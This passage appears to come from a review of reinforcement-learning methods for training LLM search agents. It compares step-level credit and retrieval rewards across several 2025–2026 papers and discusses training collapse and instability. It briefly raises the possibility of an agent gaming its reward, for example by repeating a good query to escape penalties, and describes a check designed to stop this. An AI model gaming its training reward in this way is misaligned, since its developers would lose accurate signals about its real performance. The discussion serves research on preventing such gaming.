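| Overlap, trained agent | 4.20 | 10.48 | 40.15 | 26.51 |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.87 | 7.64 | 36.02 | 8.66 |

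GiGPO's agent searched the least and wrote the best queries, with recall almost 10 points above the untrained model's. The other three methods left recall the same or lowered it. The outcome reward cut the overlap from 7.87% to 4.20%, although it doesn't penalise repetition. An agent can learn to avoid repeating itself from the final reward alone, because a good answer often needs new evidence.

IGPO's agent searched the most and repeated itself the most, but the untrained model would have repeated almost as much from the same histories (36.02%). So the repetition comes mainly from continuing to search when little was left to find, and only slightly from worse queries. Tree-GRPO made the queries much more repetitive, raising overlap from 8.66% to 26.51%.

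An agent that makes three searches with a recall of 43% each has a total recall of 129%, which is possible only if a gold document counts again each time the agent retrieves it. IGPO's recall therefore counts some gold documents more than once.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these habits to the way each method assigns credit. They argue that GiGPO's discount favours short rollouts. This explanation fits the calculation above and their experiments, in which GiGPO searched least in four of the five settings and at every search limit they tried. Training GiGPO without the discount would test the explanation directly.

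Their explanation for IGPO is weaker. They say that when the final reward is near zero, the gains dominate the update and push the agent to search too much. The same reward produced the agent that searched exactly once. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 questions was enough to bring the Qwen3-8B agent's average down from 2.99 searches to 1.47. When the researchers raised the limit to 32 turns for both training and testing, the IGPO agent averaged 2.16 searches and the outcome-reward agent 5.40. (The paper's text gives about eight for both, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

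The agent that averaged three searches also seems to have been following a routine, because it still averaged 3.00 when the test limit rose to 8, 16 or 32 turns. No average under the four-turn limit exceeds 3.00, so the answer probably takes up one turn and three searches were the most the agent could make under that limit.

IGPO's normalisation could explain both extremes, because it can reward or penalise every extra search, depending on the sign of the group's average gain. Measuring that average during training would show whether its sign differed between these runs.

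### Giving credit to the right search

A reward can fail because it measures the wrong thing or because it credits the wrong tokens. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Constructing and Assigning Retrieval Credit for Search Agents* (a different paper from the one on SSPO), Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) separately varied what the reward measured and which tokens received the credit. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 14,000 questions they had built from linked facts, so they knew which passages supported each sub-question.

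The comparison covered three signals. Coverage is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages. Coverage with dependencies counts a sub-question only when the ones it depends on also count. Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent's first search returned passages that identify the monarch as Naratheinkha and give the dynasty of his father, Narathu, but not the passage that connects the two men. Coverage is therefore 2/3. It is 1/3 when dependencies are taken into account, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has established who the father was.

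For all three signals, the reward for a search is the amount by which it raises the highest value so far, so repeating a search adds nothing. Huang and colleagues added these rewards to training in two ways. The first method multiplied a rollout's total by 0.25 and added it to the F1 reward, so all turns shared the credit. The second left the outcome advantage unchanged and compared each search's reward with that of the search at the same position in the other rollouts. The resulting credit, positive or negative, went only to the words of that query.

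The table shows average F1 over the seven usual question sets. An agent trained on F1 alone scored 51.25.

| Signal | Credit shared by the rollout | Credit for the search itself |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat the outcome reward, and each signal did better when the credit went to the search that earned it. Coverage gained the most, 3.09 points overall and 4.81 on multi-hop questions. To check that it mattered where the credit went, the researchers shuffled it among searches at the same position in different rollouts. The score fell to 52.22 for coverage and 50.39 for answer match, which is below the outcome reward's score.

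Huang and colleagues also conclude that requiring dependencies helps when rollouts share the credit and hurts when individual searches receive it. The evidence is thin. The two versions of coverage differed at any point in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts. Each question had five rollouts, so the two versions gave identical credit in at least 80% of groups. Yet the final scores with search-level credit differ by 1.38 points. The remaining groups may have had a large effect, but the gap may also reflect how much two nearly identical training runs can differ.

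The improvement seems to come from better searching. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the number of searches barely changed (2.45 against 2.55). The agents had similar F1 when they found the same share of the evidence, so the trained agent found more evidence but didn't use it any better. Answer scores rose along with coverage, so this doesn't look like reward hacking.

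The same experiment bears on a common argument for step rewards, that they supply a signal when all rollouts in a group have the same outcome. When Huang and colleagues gave search-level coverage credit only in such groups, F1 was 52.07. When they gave it only in the other groups, F1 was 54.02, almost as high as when they gave it in all groups. This is partly because rollouts with tied answers often find the same evidence too. In a sample of 768 groups, 332 had tied answer scores. Among those 332, answer match differed between rollouts in only 49 groups, and coverage with dependencies differed in only 63.

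Comparing searches by position can also penalize a search made after the agent has found the evidence. If one rollout finds a passage on its first search and another finds it on its second, the first rollout's second search has nothing left to gain and gets negative credit. Discouraging further searches at that point is often desirable, but it could also discourage a sensible check.

### A retrieval reward for wrong answers

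Jin and colleagues had tested a similar signal in May 2025 and found little benefit. They gave the agent an extra 0.1 if its answer was wrong, its format was correct and the retrieved text contained the reference answer. The table shows average exact match over the seven sets for base models:

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
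| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Three of the four scores fell, one by almost 5 points, and larger bonuses made the 7B PPO agent worse. Jin and colleagues argue that the outcome reward already trains the agent to write good queries, because finding the answer usually leads to a correct response. They add that checking for an exact string may restrict the agent's searches too much.

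Huang and colleagues used nearly the same test in their answer-match signal, and it added 1.4 points even when the whole rollout shared the credit. One difference is that Jin and colleagues give the bonus only to wrong answers that followed a useful search, which narrows the gap between those answers and right ones. A right answer earns 1 under their rule whether the agent found it or remembered it. Huang and colleagues also give the bonus to right answers, so one backed by a retrieved document earns 1.25 and one from memory earns 1. This rewards the agent for searching on questions it could otherwise answer from memory.

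The studies also differ in the model, the training questions and the outcome reward, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Training the same model with each rule would settle this. The two results are still compatible, because Huang and colleagues found their largest gains when they moved credit to individual searches, which Jin and colleagues didn't try.

### Penalties for good searches

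*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a second comparison of agents trained on the same data, with different results. It shares two authors with Zhao and colleagues' study, so the two papers aren't fully independent. This table covers Qwen2.5-7B agents trained for 205 steps. A run counts as collapsed if its reward stays below 80% of its peak for five steps in a row.

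| Method | Average F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 49.15 | Step 58 |
| Outcome reward with Deng and colleagues' extra term | 54.70 | None |
| StepSearch (PPO) | 48.36 | Not applicable |
| GiGPO | 47.79 | None |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.47 | Step 147 |
| CalibAdv, the paper's own method | 56.70 | None |

Collapsed runs are scored using the last version saved before the collapse. For the outcome-reward agent, that version had completed less than 30% of its training, so Tree-GRPO's higher score may only mean that it trained for longer before being scored. After Deng and colleagues added a term they designed to prevent collapse, the outcome reward beat StepSearch, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO. This supports their view that outcome rewards are enough once training is stable.

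StepSearch did slightly worse than the outcome reward. But the description of this run mentions only StepSearch's reward for matching reference queries, so the run may not have included the information gain reward or the redundancy penalty.

When training collapses, the agent's reasoning turns into mixtures of letters and symbols, and later into one word repeated endlessly. Wu and colleagues trace the collapse to negative advantages, which outweighed positive ones through almost all of training. A negative advantage doesn't indicate what the agent should write instead, so if most updates are negative, they push the agent away from well-formed sentences that happened to end in a wrong answer. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the rollouts in a group, but the negative ones still have more weight if every token counts equally and wrong rollouts are longer.

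Many of these penalties fall on good searches. Wu and colleagues call a document "silver" if a correct rollout for the same question also retrieved it. In the 7B runs, 44% of the penalised search turns had returned only silver documents. CalibAdv reduces the penalty for such turns. If a share $c$ of a search's results is silver and its advantage $A$ is negative, the new advantage is

$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1-c)$$

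A search with an advantage of −0.5 and two silver documents out of three therefore gets −0.17. The method can remove a penalty but can't turn it into a reward, which limits what an agent could gain from gaming it. An agent might still escape penalties by repeating a good query, so the program sets $c$ to zero when the reasoning or the results are too similar to those of an earlier turn.

Silver documents are a rough guide to which searches help, since a correct rollout can also retrieve useless documents. A model judge rated as helpful 83% of the searches that returned only silver documents and 17% of those that returned none. Replacing the silver-document rule with scores from DeepSeek-V3.2 gave almost the same F1 (56.74) but took 67% longer.

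CalibAdv also inserts the tag that opens the agent's reasoning, so the agent doesn't have to learn to write it, and scales up positive advantages on the final answer to balance the negative ones. Inserting the tag alone raised F1 from 49.15 to 52.63, about the same as Tree-GRPO's score. Reducing the penalties for good searches raised it to 56.25, and balancing the advantages on the final answer added another 0.45. When Wu and colleagues instead halved every penalty on a search, good or bad, the full method still reached 55.1. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from milder penalties in general.

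### How much instability could explain

Instability could account for many of the differences between methods. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the best method changes with settings unrelated to the reward. With Qwen3-8B and JSON, the outcome reward leads at a limit of 4 turns, IGPO at 8, GiGPO at 16 and IGPO again at 32. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tags, Tree-GRPO leads at a batch size of 32 but comes last at 64, where the outcome reward leads by 1.7 points. IGPO also comes first when the researchers drop the training questions with missing evidence.

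Zhao and colleagues report 19 set-ups on the full question mix that vary the model, format, batch size, turn limit or amount of data. The outcome reward scores highest in 11 of them, GiGPO in 4, and IGPO and Tree-GRPO in 2 each. Many of the leads are under a point. In the longer runs, scores usually peaked in the first half and then fell, so the ranking also depends on when training stops.

IGPO scored below the outcome reward in all ten set-ups with Qwen2.5 models, once by more than 30 points, which is too consistent to dismiss as noise. With Qwen3-8B, it was ahead in four set-ups and behind in five. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the confidence reward depends on the model, even if their account of the base model's failure is doubtful. The Qwen2.5 results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' rerun, in which IGPO beat Search-R1 by about 3 points at 7B.

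Training instability is less likely to explain Huang and colleagues' main result. Crediting individual searches beat the outcome reward alone with all three signals, and shuffling that credit removed most or all of the gain. Instability is also less likely to explain the 3.6-point F1 gain from Wu and colleagues' reduced penalties, because the version they were compared with also trained to the end. Both methods keep the outcome reward and adjust the credit for a search by comparing it with other rollouts of the same question. The comparisons that favour the outcome reward didn't test that combination with gold or silver documents.

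The tables give one score for each set-up, and repeating the runs would show which of these gaps are real. Zhao and colleagues trained about 100 agents, each for 3 to 50 hours on eight H200 processors, with eight more to run the search engine. Because the runs needed so much compute, they covered many set-ups rather than repeat each one.
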